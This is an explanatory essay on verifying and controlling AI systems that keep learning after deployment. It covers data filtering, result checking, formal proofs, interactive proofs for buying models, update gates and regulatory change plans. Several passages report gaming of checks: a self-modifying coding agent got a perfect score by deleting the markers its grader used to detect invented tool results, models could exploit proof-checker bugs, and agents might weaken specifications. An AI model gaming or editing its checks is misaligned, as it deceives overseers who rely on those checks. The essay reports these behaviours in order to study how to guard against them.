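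The filtered models still did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the models' context. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

Filtering the training data limits a skill the system learns from it but leaves most of the system's ability to learn intact. Removing every labelled face from the detector's training data would not stop it from using a folder of staff photographs that somebody gave it later. This failure matters a great deal for agents that learn through notes or search tools.

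The resistance to retraining has also been shown only for a limited amount of fine-tuning, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be a greater obstacle than computing power, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. They also stress that a different attack might work better than theirs.

Later experiments suggest that the protection can be much weaker. *DETER* (2026) reports that, at the largest scale tested, a filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. Training the model against predicting medical text raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.010% of the amount used in its original training. O'Brien instead measured how well models answered specialist questions, so the two results don't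 contradict each other. But anyone who relies on a filter should check how well it limits the capability they care about.

Filtering training data seems to have a more lasting effect than removing knowledge after training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), for a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing a filter that deleted individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading removal method. But larger models needed less retraining to recover, as a share of their original training.

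*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that predict the results of laboratory measurements on proteins. The researchers withheld data on viruses from one model's pretraining, then fine-tuned it on measurements that included viral proteins. This closed part of the performance gap with an unfiltered model. When they trained it on the withheld data before fine-tuning, no measurable gap remained. The filtered model had lacked the knowledge but could still learn it.

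### Core and periphery

*Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more general way to think about limiting the uncontrolled solution space, which Shadab and Salado, two of the paper's researchers, helped describe in 2021. It argues that engineers usually design a system in parts, each with its own inputs and outputs. This works less well for what the paper calls a closed system, one whose outputs change its later inputs, as a detector's alarms change what guards do on camera.

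Their starting point is the Law of Requisite Variety, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It says that

min V<sub>Z</sub> = max(V<sub>X</sub> − V<sub>Y</sub>, 0),

where V<sub>X</sub> is the variety of disturbances from the environment, V<sub>Y</sub> the variety of the system's responses and V<sub>Z</sub> the variety of outcomes, all in bits. If a building faces eight equally likely kinds of incident (3 bits) and the detector has four equally likely responses (2 bits), at least 1 bit of variety remains in the outcomes. The owner therefore cannot get the same good outcome every time. To control outcomes in a more varied world, the system needs more varied responses, so restricting them has a price.

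Cody and colleagues then compare the system's inputs and outputs at two times. The core is whatever stayed the same, and the periphery is whatever changed. Engineers can write ordinary requirements for the core. In a neural network, the core would include the procedures that pass information between layers and adjust the weights, and the periphery would include the weights and the training data.

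This definition does not fully restrict what the system can learn. Engineers can identify the core only after watching the system change, and the definition does not require the core to stay the same afterwards.

In *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025) looked for the pattern in a real network. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, for 40 passes through a set of pictures in ten categories, then retrained it for another 40 on a similar set with 100 categories. For each fully connected layer, they calculated the entropy of the weights from the relative sizes of a matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. At least three layers changed little in entropy, and the middle layers changed most. The researchers treated the stable layers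 as the core and the others as the periphery.

This is weak evidence that the division is useful. The experiment covered one network and one change of data, and did not test whether the stable layers controlled any behaviour an engineer would want to preserve. A matrix's entropy also stays the same if every number doubles or if two of its rows are swapped, so a layer can behave differently without its entropy changing.

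The paper also tries to define when the core dominates, but its mathematics contains an error. In one step, it claims that H(P) ≤ H(C|P) whenever H(C) ≥ H(P), where C is the core, P the periphery and H the entropy. This is false if C and P both record the same fair coin toss. Each then has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing P leaves no uncertainty about C, so H(C|P) is 0, which is less than H(P).

Shadab and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to determine how engineers could apply the idea. They hope it will help designers fix some features early to regulate what a system does later. This would require a way to choose the core in advance, hold it fixed and show which outcomes it controls. A shield already does this on a small scale, since it stays the same while the learner changes.

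### What restrictions cost

All the workable restrictions require somebody to say what the system must not do or know. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address bad behaviour the user never considered. For example, a detector that has learned to ignore the loading bay would still satisfy every rule about doors and faces. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark as their target, so they did not have to decide for themselves which biology knowledge was acceptable. They also found that filtering seems better suited to precise knowledge than to general tendencies, such as producing toxic text.

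Restrictions also exclude good solutions. If water never actually enters the tank faster than 1.5 litres a second, the learner could safely open the valve at 94 litres, but the shield blocks this because its model allows for up to 2 litres a second. The engineers could improve the model, but only by learning more about the tank. A learner's owner often has to choose a restriction before anyone has such knowledge, and may never find out which solutions it excluded. Where nobody can state a suitable restriction in advance, checking each solution after the system produces it may be easier.

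Restricting what a system can learn is most worthwhile when the dangerous actions are few and easy to name, and useful solutions rarely need them, as with locking doors during a fire. Identifying employees is much harder to rule out, because the owner may want the detector to notice that the same stranger has come back three nights in a row. A restriction strong enough to stop it from recognising employees would probably stop it from recognising the stranger too.

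## Checking each solution the learner produces

Engineers can also leave the learner unrestricted and check each answer before anyone relies on it. Like a shield, the checker stays the same while the learner changes, so it doesn't matter how the learner found an answer. The approach works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

Factorisation is the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division means trying 22 primes that fail before reaching 83, while checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a thousandth of a second, but if the primes are well chosen, no published method could recover them from their product in a lifetime on ordinary computers.

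### Result checking

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general method in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A result checker receives a program P, an input x and P's answer, and may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept if P is correct on every input, and reject if P's answer to x is wrong. If P's answer to x is correct but P fails on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. The checker must also be faster than any program that solves the problem, so engineers cannot use a second solver that might make the same mistakes.

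Suppose a program multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns C. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check that compares A(Br) with Cr, where r is a list of 1,000 random zeros and ones. This takes about 3 million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so the chance of missing the error with 20 random lists is less than one in a million.

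A checker can also test an answer by running the program again on related inputs. Suppose P compares wiring diagrams and reports that two of them differ, however their parts are relabeled. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and runs P to see whether the result matches the first diagram. If the diagrams differ, a correct P will report a match exactly when the checker picked the first one. If they are the same diagram with different labels, the shuffled copy contains no clue to which one was picked, so P's answer will be wrong about the pick half the time.

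Blum and Kannan assume that P is a fixed program, so its answer to one question cannot depend on the questions before it. A learner may change as it answers, so the tester should test a frozen copy of it.

### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose an algorithm reports that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. Two divisions show that 21 divides both numbers, but not that it is the greatest number to do so. The algorithm therefore also returns −3 and 7, because

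−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must divide the left side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

Witnesses are especially useful when the answer is no. Suppose a building's owner wants to put the cameras on two radio channels so that no neighbouring cameras share one. If this is possible, the witness is a list of each camera's channel. If it is impossible, the witness is a loop of neighbouring cameras with an odd number of cameras in it. The channels would have to alternate around the loop, so the first and last cameras, which are neighbours, would share a channel. The owner can check either witness by hand, even if the answer came from a neural network that nobody understands.

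### Proofs about 123 software libraries

When the claim is about a program, the witness can be a formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step. Until recently, such proofs took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude wrote formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

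The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The team turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements about the compiled programs, and Claude tried to prove them. Claude succeeded for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each proof shows that the program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could never have covered all of these inputs, because there are more than 10<sup>150,000,000</sup> of them.

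The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude could not prove every statement it tried, and a failure may mean either that the program has a fault or only that Claude did not find the proof.

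Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because they are written for Rocq, a proof-checking program whose small core, the kernel, tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again. So the validity of these proofs doesn't depend on how Claude learned to write them, or on whether it could do the same for a 124th library.

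Mathematical proofs show the same advantage. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took people months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked version in 11 days. That version is 13 million lines long, far too long for anyone to referee by hand, but a computer can check it.

People still have to trust the proof checker's kernel, the statement it checks and the model of the machine. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal description of the RISC-V processor, which their proofs relied on. If that description is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real chip.

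It also matters who writes the specifications. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents in 1,595 working sessions to prove that parts of a decompression library handle memory safely. The agents wrote the proofs, but people kept control of the specifications. This is the right division of labour, because an agent that could change a specification might weaken it to make the proof easier.

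Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, which is reasonable for a model that makes ordinary mistakes. But if developers train a model by rewarding accepted proofs, the model can learn to exploit a bug in the checker's kernel, as it could with any other faulty grader. Running every proof through a second, independently written checker would reduce this risk.

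### Buying a trained model

A formal proof can cover a program completely because all of its code can be examined. How well a detector recognises intruders also depends on what passes its cameras, which testers can only sample. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who claims to have collected good data and trained a good model, and offers it for $1,000,000. The model is 80% accurate on the seller's test. With 2,000 examples of their own, buyers can confirm that figure to within about 3 percentage points, but they still don't know whether 80% is good, because a competent seller might have reached 95%.

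Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, worked out how the seller could convince the buyer. The seller is the prover, who has trained a model and may be lying. The buyer is the verifier. In the simplest version, both can draw labelled examples at random from the same source, but the verifier wants to draw far fewer. They exchange messages, and the verifier then accepts a rule h or rejects the deal. An acceptable rule satisfies

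L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where L(h) is the rule's error rate on that source, H is a hypothesis class that both sides know, L(H) is the lowest error rate that rules in H can achieve, and ε is a small allowance. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a rule that satisfies the inequality with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: whatever a dishonest prover does, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier accepts a rule that violates the inequality with probability at most δ.

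If the verifier knows that some rule in H makes no errors, a simple test of h is enough, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the size of H. Otherwise the verifier needs evidence that no rule in H does much better than h.

For some classes, the prover can easily supply that evidence. Suppose H contains the rules that sound an alarm when more than k pixels change, and the seller's rule has an error rate of 12%. The seller claims that 10% of all clips show an intruder but fewer than 500 changed pixels, and that another 10% show no intruder but more than 700 changed pixels. If k is 500 or more, the rule misses every intruder in the first group. If k is below 500, it raises a false alarm on every clip in the second. Every rule in H therefore gets at least 10% of clips wrong, and the seller's rule is within 2 percentage points of the best. The buyer only has to check the three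 percentages on a modest sample.

### When verifying takes less data than learning

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this argument to rules made of d separate thresholds, each for its own range of inputs. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. If the buyer will accept an error rate of up to twice the best possible, plus ε, the verifier needs only about √d examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. When d is 10,000, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000.

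The verifier needs less data because it doesn't estimate the error in each range separately. The prover states how the errors are spread over the ranges, and the verifier tests whether its own sample fits. If the errors were really concentrated in a few ranges, the sample would hit the same range more often than the stated spread predicts. Such repeats show up after about √d draws, just as two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday although the year has 365 days. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that, in general, verifying a learned rule in this way is closely related to testing whether data follow a stated distribution.

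Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the doubling of the error for a similar class of rules, those that answer yes inside any of d intervals. They also proved that if the data can come from any distribution, the verifier always needs at least about √d/ε² examples. In this bound, d is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity equal to the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

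So a verifier can save a lot of data, but no more than this square root allows. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which it saves almost nothing. The prover may also need extra examples. In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol for intervals, the number of examples an honest prover uses grows roughly with d², while the number needed to learn a good rule grows only with d.

The verifier can also use data that is easier to collect than the prover's. For example, a seller (the prover) with a studio can stage any scene and record the right response, while the buyer (the verifier) has only the footage that the cameras happened to capture. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a protocol for this situation that works for a broad class of rules, including decision trees. The verifier asks the prover to label particular inputs, including some whose labels the verifier already knows from its own sample.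 The prover can't tell which inputs these are, so it risks being caught whenever it gives a false label.

In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) added protocols for further classes. One covers rules that depend on only k of the n available inputs. The verifier needs a number of random examples that grows with 2<sup>k</sup> but doesn't depend on n, so verifying a rule that uses five sensors takes no more examples in a building with a million sensors than in one with ten. They also showed that for any class, a constant number of labelled examples is enough if the honest prover may use unlimited computing power and each input always has the same label. Real sellers don't have unlimited computing power, so this result is mainly of theoretical interest.

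### The class has to be named first

All these guarantees compare h only with the best rule in H, which may be poor, and somebody has to specify H before the proof begins. A larger H makes the comparison more demanding but also harder to verify. The buyer could choose every rule that a particular neural network can represent, but the efficient protocols above, which cover thresholds, intervals, decision trees and simple circuits, don't cover a network with millions of weights. For an agent that can write and run any program, only the size of its memory limits d. The problem of an uncontrolled solution space therefore partly remains, because a verifier can compare the learner's solution only with alternatives that somebody has described.

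Mutreja and Shafer avoid this problem by naming an algorithm instead of a class. The verifier then makes sure that h is, on average, at most ε worse than what that algorithm would have produced. This suits neural networks, which usually work well in practice without any proof that they come close to the best rule. *Refereed Learning* (2025) goes further and studies how to judge an opaque model without knowing how it was trained.

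A buyer who knows what error rate is acceptable doesn't need a comparison. They can test the solution on fresh footage and use a Hoeffding margin, which doesn't depend on H, to check whether it meets that rate. The interactive protocols help when nobody knows what error rate is achievable, which is common with new kinds of task. Either way, the result applies only to the source of the examples.

### Models that prove their own answers

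A low average error rate does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues propose training a model to give an answer and then prove the answer correct by exchanging messages with a fixed verification algorithm, V. They call such a model self-proving.

The model and the verifier V have separate reliability guarantees. For inputs from a given distribution, the model will, with high probability, give a correct answer that V accepts. V is very unlikely to accept a wrong answer on any input, no matter which model gives it. For example, V might require a model that finds greatest common divisors to also return two multipliers, as the certifying algorithm did. If the model returned 7 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, no integer multipliers could combine the two numbers to make 7, because every such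 combination is a multiple of 21.

This property is useful in a system that keeps learning. If an update damages the model, or the inputs change, V may accept fewer of the model's answers, but those it accepts will still be right. The user gets no answer instead of a wrong one, much as when a Seldonian algorithm reports "no solution found".

### Tasks without a cheap check

All of these methods require someone to define a correct answer precisely enough for a program to check it. The detector's task is harder to check than a product of two primes. A guard can check an alarm by walking to the camera, but to confirm that the detector missed no one, guards would have to search the building all night, which is the work the owner bought the detector to avoid. If they check only the alarms, they won't learn about the intruders it missed.

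Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For instance, an online shop that lets one customer cancel another's order may never crash.

Engineers could write down that rule and prove that the shop's program obeys it, but only after somebody has thought of it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. The library proofs illustrate this, because a library that rejected every file would also never crash. The xv6 proofs don't establish that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't read another's data. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles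 (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but observes that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean very different things by the term.

Sometimes engineers can only test whether a specification is right. The project with Theorem also produced a new interpreter, a program that runs code written in part of the Python language, along with a proof that it follows Python's rules as the team had formalised them. The proof didn't establish that the team had formalised the rules correctly, so they also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed 99.95% of the time and that the rest were known edge cases.

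A perfect specification of correct answers would still leave out the ability to learn. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes the full obligation as

L<sub>min</sub> ⊆ L<sub>system</sub> ⊆ L<sub>max</sub>,

where L<sub>system</sub> is the set of behaviours the system can produce, L<sub>min</sub> contains those it must be able to produce and L<sub>max</sub> those it may produce. A checker that blocks every bad answer enforces the right-hand side. As Gopinath notes, a system that refuses every task satisfies that side too.

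The left-hand side is a presence claim, and a correct answer supports it only for today's task. If drones appear tomorrow and the detector can't learn to recognise them, a perfect checker will reject all of the detector's reports about drones, but the owner will still need a detector that can spot them.

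## Approving updates after deployment

The detector can learn to recognise drones only if someone allows changes to it after its last test. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats such changes as necessary for any system that will encounter things its designers did not foresee. The system's engineers need a permanent process for collecting training and verification data on each new kind of object, retraining the system and adjusting how it responds.

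An update gate is a test that a changed version of a system must pass before it replaces the version in use. With a gate, engineers only have to judge the next version, which already exists when they test it, rather than predict everything the system might become.

### How an update gate works

Suppose the detector's engineers consider one update a month:

1. On 1 June, they save a snapshot of the approved detector and switch off its learning, including its note-taking, so that it keeps working as they approved it.
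2. They start a copy from the snapshot and let the copy learn from June's footage.
3. On 1 July, they freeze the copy and test it on clips it has never seen.
4. If the copy passes, it replaces the approved version. If it fails, they delete it or let it learn for longer, and the approved version stays in use.
5. They keep the old snapshot so that they can restore it if the new version causes trouble.

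The test has to cover old skills as well as new ones, in case the copy has lost some. Safeguards also need to be tested against both old and new attacks. NIST advises developers to keep updating their guardrails, and a change that blocks one attack may let an older one through.

To check an old skill, the engineers can run both versions on the same clips and approve the copy if

d − 1.645s ≥ −m.

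Here d is the copy's success rate minus the approved version's, s is the standard error of d, and m is the largest loss the engineers will accept. With enough clips, a copy that is truly worse by more than m passes at most about 5% of the time. Suppose the versions disagree on 40 of 1,000 clips, and each is right on 20 of those. Then d is 0 and s is 0.0063. The copy passes if m is 0.02 but fails if m is 0.01, even though it did as well as the approved version.

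Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to lower the success rate by one percentage point from the previous version, twenty updates could lower it from 95% to 75%. The engineers should therefore compare every copy with the original version too.

A gate also delays learning. If drones first appear on 2 June, the detector may miss them for the rest of the month, even if the copy has learned to spot them by the 10th. Testing every night would shorten the delay, but the engineers would need far more test clips.

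Restoring a snapshot helps only if somebody notices that the new version is worse. Suppose the new version misses 20% of intruders and the owner tests it with one staged break-in a week. The chance that at least one of the first four tests exposes the problem is 59%. Restoring the old version also can't undo a burglary that the new one missed, and it discards whatever the new one had learned correctly.

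### When a test teaches the system

The last of the four challenges that Shadab and colleagues described in 2021 is that a system can learn from every test it takes. It is then in a state that nobody has tested. Engineers can't fully control what it learns, because the test itself may contain mistakes. They may also be unable to reverse the change without erasing everything the system had learned before.

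Engineers usually test parts first, then assemblies, then the whole system, so a part that learns may change several times before delivery. Shadab and colleagues suspect that design and verification will have to merge, with success criteria that change during testing. Changing the criteria is risky because engineers under pressure to deliver can keep adjusting them until the system passes.

For software, the engineers can answer most of this challenge by saving a snapshot of the copy just before the test and installing that snapshot rather than the tested copy.

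This reply fails when part of the system lies outside the snapshot:

- Physical parts: engineers can restore a walking robot's program after a fall, but not its bent leg.
- Shared memory: if several detectors write to one store and the test copy stays connected, a staged burglary ends up in the notes of all the others. Deleting the note later won't undo what they did after reading it.
- Rented models: an agent may depend on another company's model, which that company can change at any time.
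- People: guards who have just taken part in a drill may be more alert than usual, or may dismiss the next real alarm as another drill.

The engineers learn from tests as well. If the copy misses crawling intruders, the engineers may add crawling footage to its training before the next attempt. The test results then partly shape the next copy, even though its training included no test clips.

### Twenty updates and one allowance for error

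Suppose an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing the gate. If the engineers test twenty such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64%.

If only four of the twenty updates are unacceptable, the chance of approving at least one of them is 19%. One wrong approval can have lasting effects, because later copies start from the version that should have failed.

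To limit the total risk, the engineers can give each update a smaller allowance than the last. One choice for update t is

α<sub>t</sub> = 0.05 / (t(t + 1)).

The first update gets an allowance of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twentieth 0.012%. However many updates follow, the allowances never add up to more than 5%. The chance that the gate ever passes an unacceptable update is therefore at most 5%, whether or not the results are independent.

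The stricter tests need more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of five percentage points requires about 600 clips at an allowance of 5% and about 1,800 at the twentieth update's allowance. If the engineers don't collect the extra clips, they will reject more good updates.

These allowances assume that earlier results have not influenced what the engineers are now testing. The easiest way to ensure this is to use fresh clips each time, which would take about 29,500 clips for twenty updates. Reusing one set needs far fewer clips, but the engineers may gradually fit the detector to it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (2015) with random labels, which no rule can predict correctly more than half the time. By repeatedly consulting the same test set, they produced a classifier that appeared to be right more than 60% of the time.

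One remedy is to tell the engineers only whether each copy passed. Twenty such answers can form about a million different sequences, so they can lead the engineers to at most about a million different copies. A set of roughly 3,400 clips is large enough to allow for all of them at the same margin, provided the engineers learn nothing else about the clips.

Dwork and colleagues' method also lets engineers see scores. For each question, a program compares the result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the two differ by less than a slightly random threshold, it reports the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test clips. Otherwise, it reports the test result with some random noise added. Engineers can ask a huge number of questions, but they need new test data once the program has reported a fixed number of test results.

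Clips from June can't show whether a copy recognises drones that first appear in August, so an approval test for new skills needs new clips.

### Proof of benefit or a test score

A gate could avoid chance errors by demanding a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine of this kind in 2003, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code. It first has to prove that

u(switch) > u(continue),

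where u(switch) is the expected benefit of adopting the new code now, and u(continue) is the expected benefit of keeping the old code and searching for something better. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible implementation remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents appeared.

The machine would need a formal description of its surroundings as well as its code. For example, to prove that a new alarm rule will catch more intruders, the detector would need axioms about how intruders behave. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show that proving things about programs now takes much less effort, but nobody has comparable axioms for the behavior of intruders.

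*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one as a parent and has it modify its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives any agent that can still edit code. It can keep agents that score worse than their parents, since later versions of them may score better. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, the best score rose from 20% to 50%.

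Any search like this is likely to raise the best score somewhat through luck alone. If 80 agents could each solve half of all tasks and took a 200-task test, the best would score about 59%. A rise of 30 points is too large to explain that way, so the method did find better agents. It still gives no guarantee about any single change, and an owner who wanted to install the winner should test it on fresh tasks first.

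In the same project, the researchers wanted an agent to stop inventing the results of tools it had not run. One version instead got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results.

The agents in this experiment could not change how the system picked parents or maintained the archive, though the researchers suggest allowing this in future. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the later systems Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This may help them improve, but engineers who need to certify the result should keep the gate, its data and its pass marks where the learner cannot alter them.

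A gate based on current scores may also reject the best learner. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of clades (an agent and its descendants). This comes closer to measuring learning capability, but using it for a gate would require producing and testing an agent's descendants before judging the agent.

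### What regulators allow

Regulators have to decide which updates a company may approve for itself. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, changes that follow the plan need no new marketing application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

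The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The 2024 edition, which it replaced, details the checks an update must pass. The maker keeps test data separate from training data and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. It also commits in advance to recording any change that fails and not implementing it. Automatic updates are eligible, and the FDA suggests limiting the extent of the changes they make.

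The 2024 edition allows a retest if the cause of a failure is unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a server crashed during the test. But a company that looks hard enough for such causes can get extra attempts, and each gives a bad update another chance to pass.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 edition, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as two measures of accuracy stay above set levels. A retrained version that processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy needs no new application. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the maker has to apply again, because the plan did not include that change.

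Such plans suit a system that learns to perform an existing function better or to handle similar inputs. They are much less useful when the solution space is uncontrolled, because the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes and requires the device to keep its intended use. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, asked how specific a plan can be for mental-health devices built on generative AI.

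The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in August. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorisation in return for strong monitoring, re-evaluation and control of changes afterwards. Makers can't rely on this yet because the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

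The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. These need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and Article 43 requires a new one after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented it at the first assessment. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body reviews the planned changes beforehand.

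Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that a learner's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. For example, a detector that has learned to ignore the loading bay raises no alarms there, so no guard checks it and the detector gets no footage labelled as a missed intruder.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these rules from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers therefore have to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

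Aviation is stricter. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, limits its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that finish training before approval and then stay frozen. SAE ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing, has the same restriction. Engineers can still retrain a model on the ground, but the result is a design change and goes through the usual approval process.

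| Rules | Changes allowed without fresh approval | Changes that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Specific changes in an authorised plan, if they pass the plan's tests | Significant changes that are outside the plan or depart from its methods |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn | Changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose |
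| EASA, aircraft | None that a system makes by learning in service | All design changes, though authorised companies may approve minor ones themselves |

The American and European rules both require a company to describe changes before the learner has the experiences that would prompt them. An update for drones qualifies only if the company foresaw drones or worded the plan broadly enough to include them. A better plan for a learner would specify the tests instead of the solutions. For example, it could allow the detector to learn to recognise any new kind of moving object, provided it spots 95% of staged examples and its corridor score stays within one point of the original. The FDA probably would not accept a plan this broad, because it prefers specific changes.

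### Adapting far from Earth

An outside approver may also be too far away. *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, by Salado and others, discusses spacecraft for places such as Neptune's moon Triton, where long delays and limited bandwidth make it impractical to control every decision from Earth. NASA explored Mars through 22 missions, each building on earlier ones. The trip to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so the same approach there would take centuries. The paper therefore proposes exploring each new world in one or a few missions, with spacecraft that adapt to what they find.

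Past missions show why engineers can't write all the requirements before launch. When OSIRIS-REx reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was so rocky that the team judged its planned laser-based navigation too risky for touchdown and switched to an experimental image-based method.

The roadmap proposes verifying the spacecraft's capacity to adapt, continuing to test it during the mission, and judging it somewhat as examiners judge pilots. Examiners test a pilot on a sample of possible emergencies, often in a simulator. The pilot then gets a licence for particular kinds of aircraft and returns for further checks. Engineers could test the spacecraft on simulated terrain that wasn't used in its training. After arrival, it would start with simple, low-risk tasks such as taking pictures from orbit, and its results could inform the decision about whether it was ready to drive or drill.

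Testing on a copy is less reliable here because a copy of the spacecraft's software doesn't include the ground beneath it. The Perseverance rover's first attempt to collect a rock sample failed because the rock was unexpectedly brittle and crumbled to powder. The attempt would probably have succeeded in a simulator built on the team's earlier expectations.

The comparison with pilots also has a serious weakness. Regulators have decades of records on how people who passed these checks went on to fly, and can expect the next candidate to learn in roughly the same way. A new kind of spacecraft has no such record, and its failures may be nothing like a person's.

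The proposal came from a workshop, and its three missions are still concepts. The change of plan at Bennu is good evidence that a mission may need to adapt in flight. However, engineers on Earth chose and approved that change, so it is not evidence that a spacecraft can safely approve its own.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

An update that passes the gate may still undermine some of the evidence in the system's safety case. Continuous assurance means revising that case throughout the system's life. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that engineers mostly do this by hand, at high cost and with many errors.

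They propose linking each claim in the case to its evidence and, where possible, to a monitor that checks the claim's assumptions while the system runs. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95, software reopens the claim. After an update, the software sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which claims to re-establish first, based on their importance for safety and the cost of new evidence, and whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

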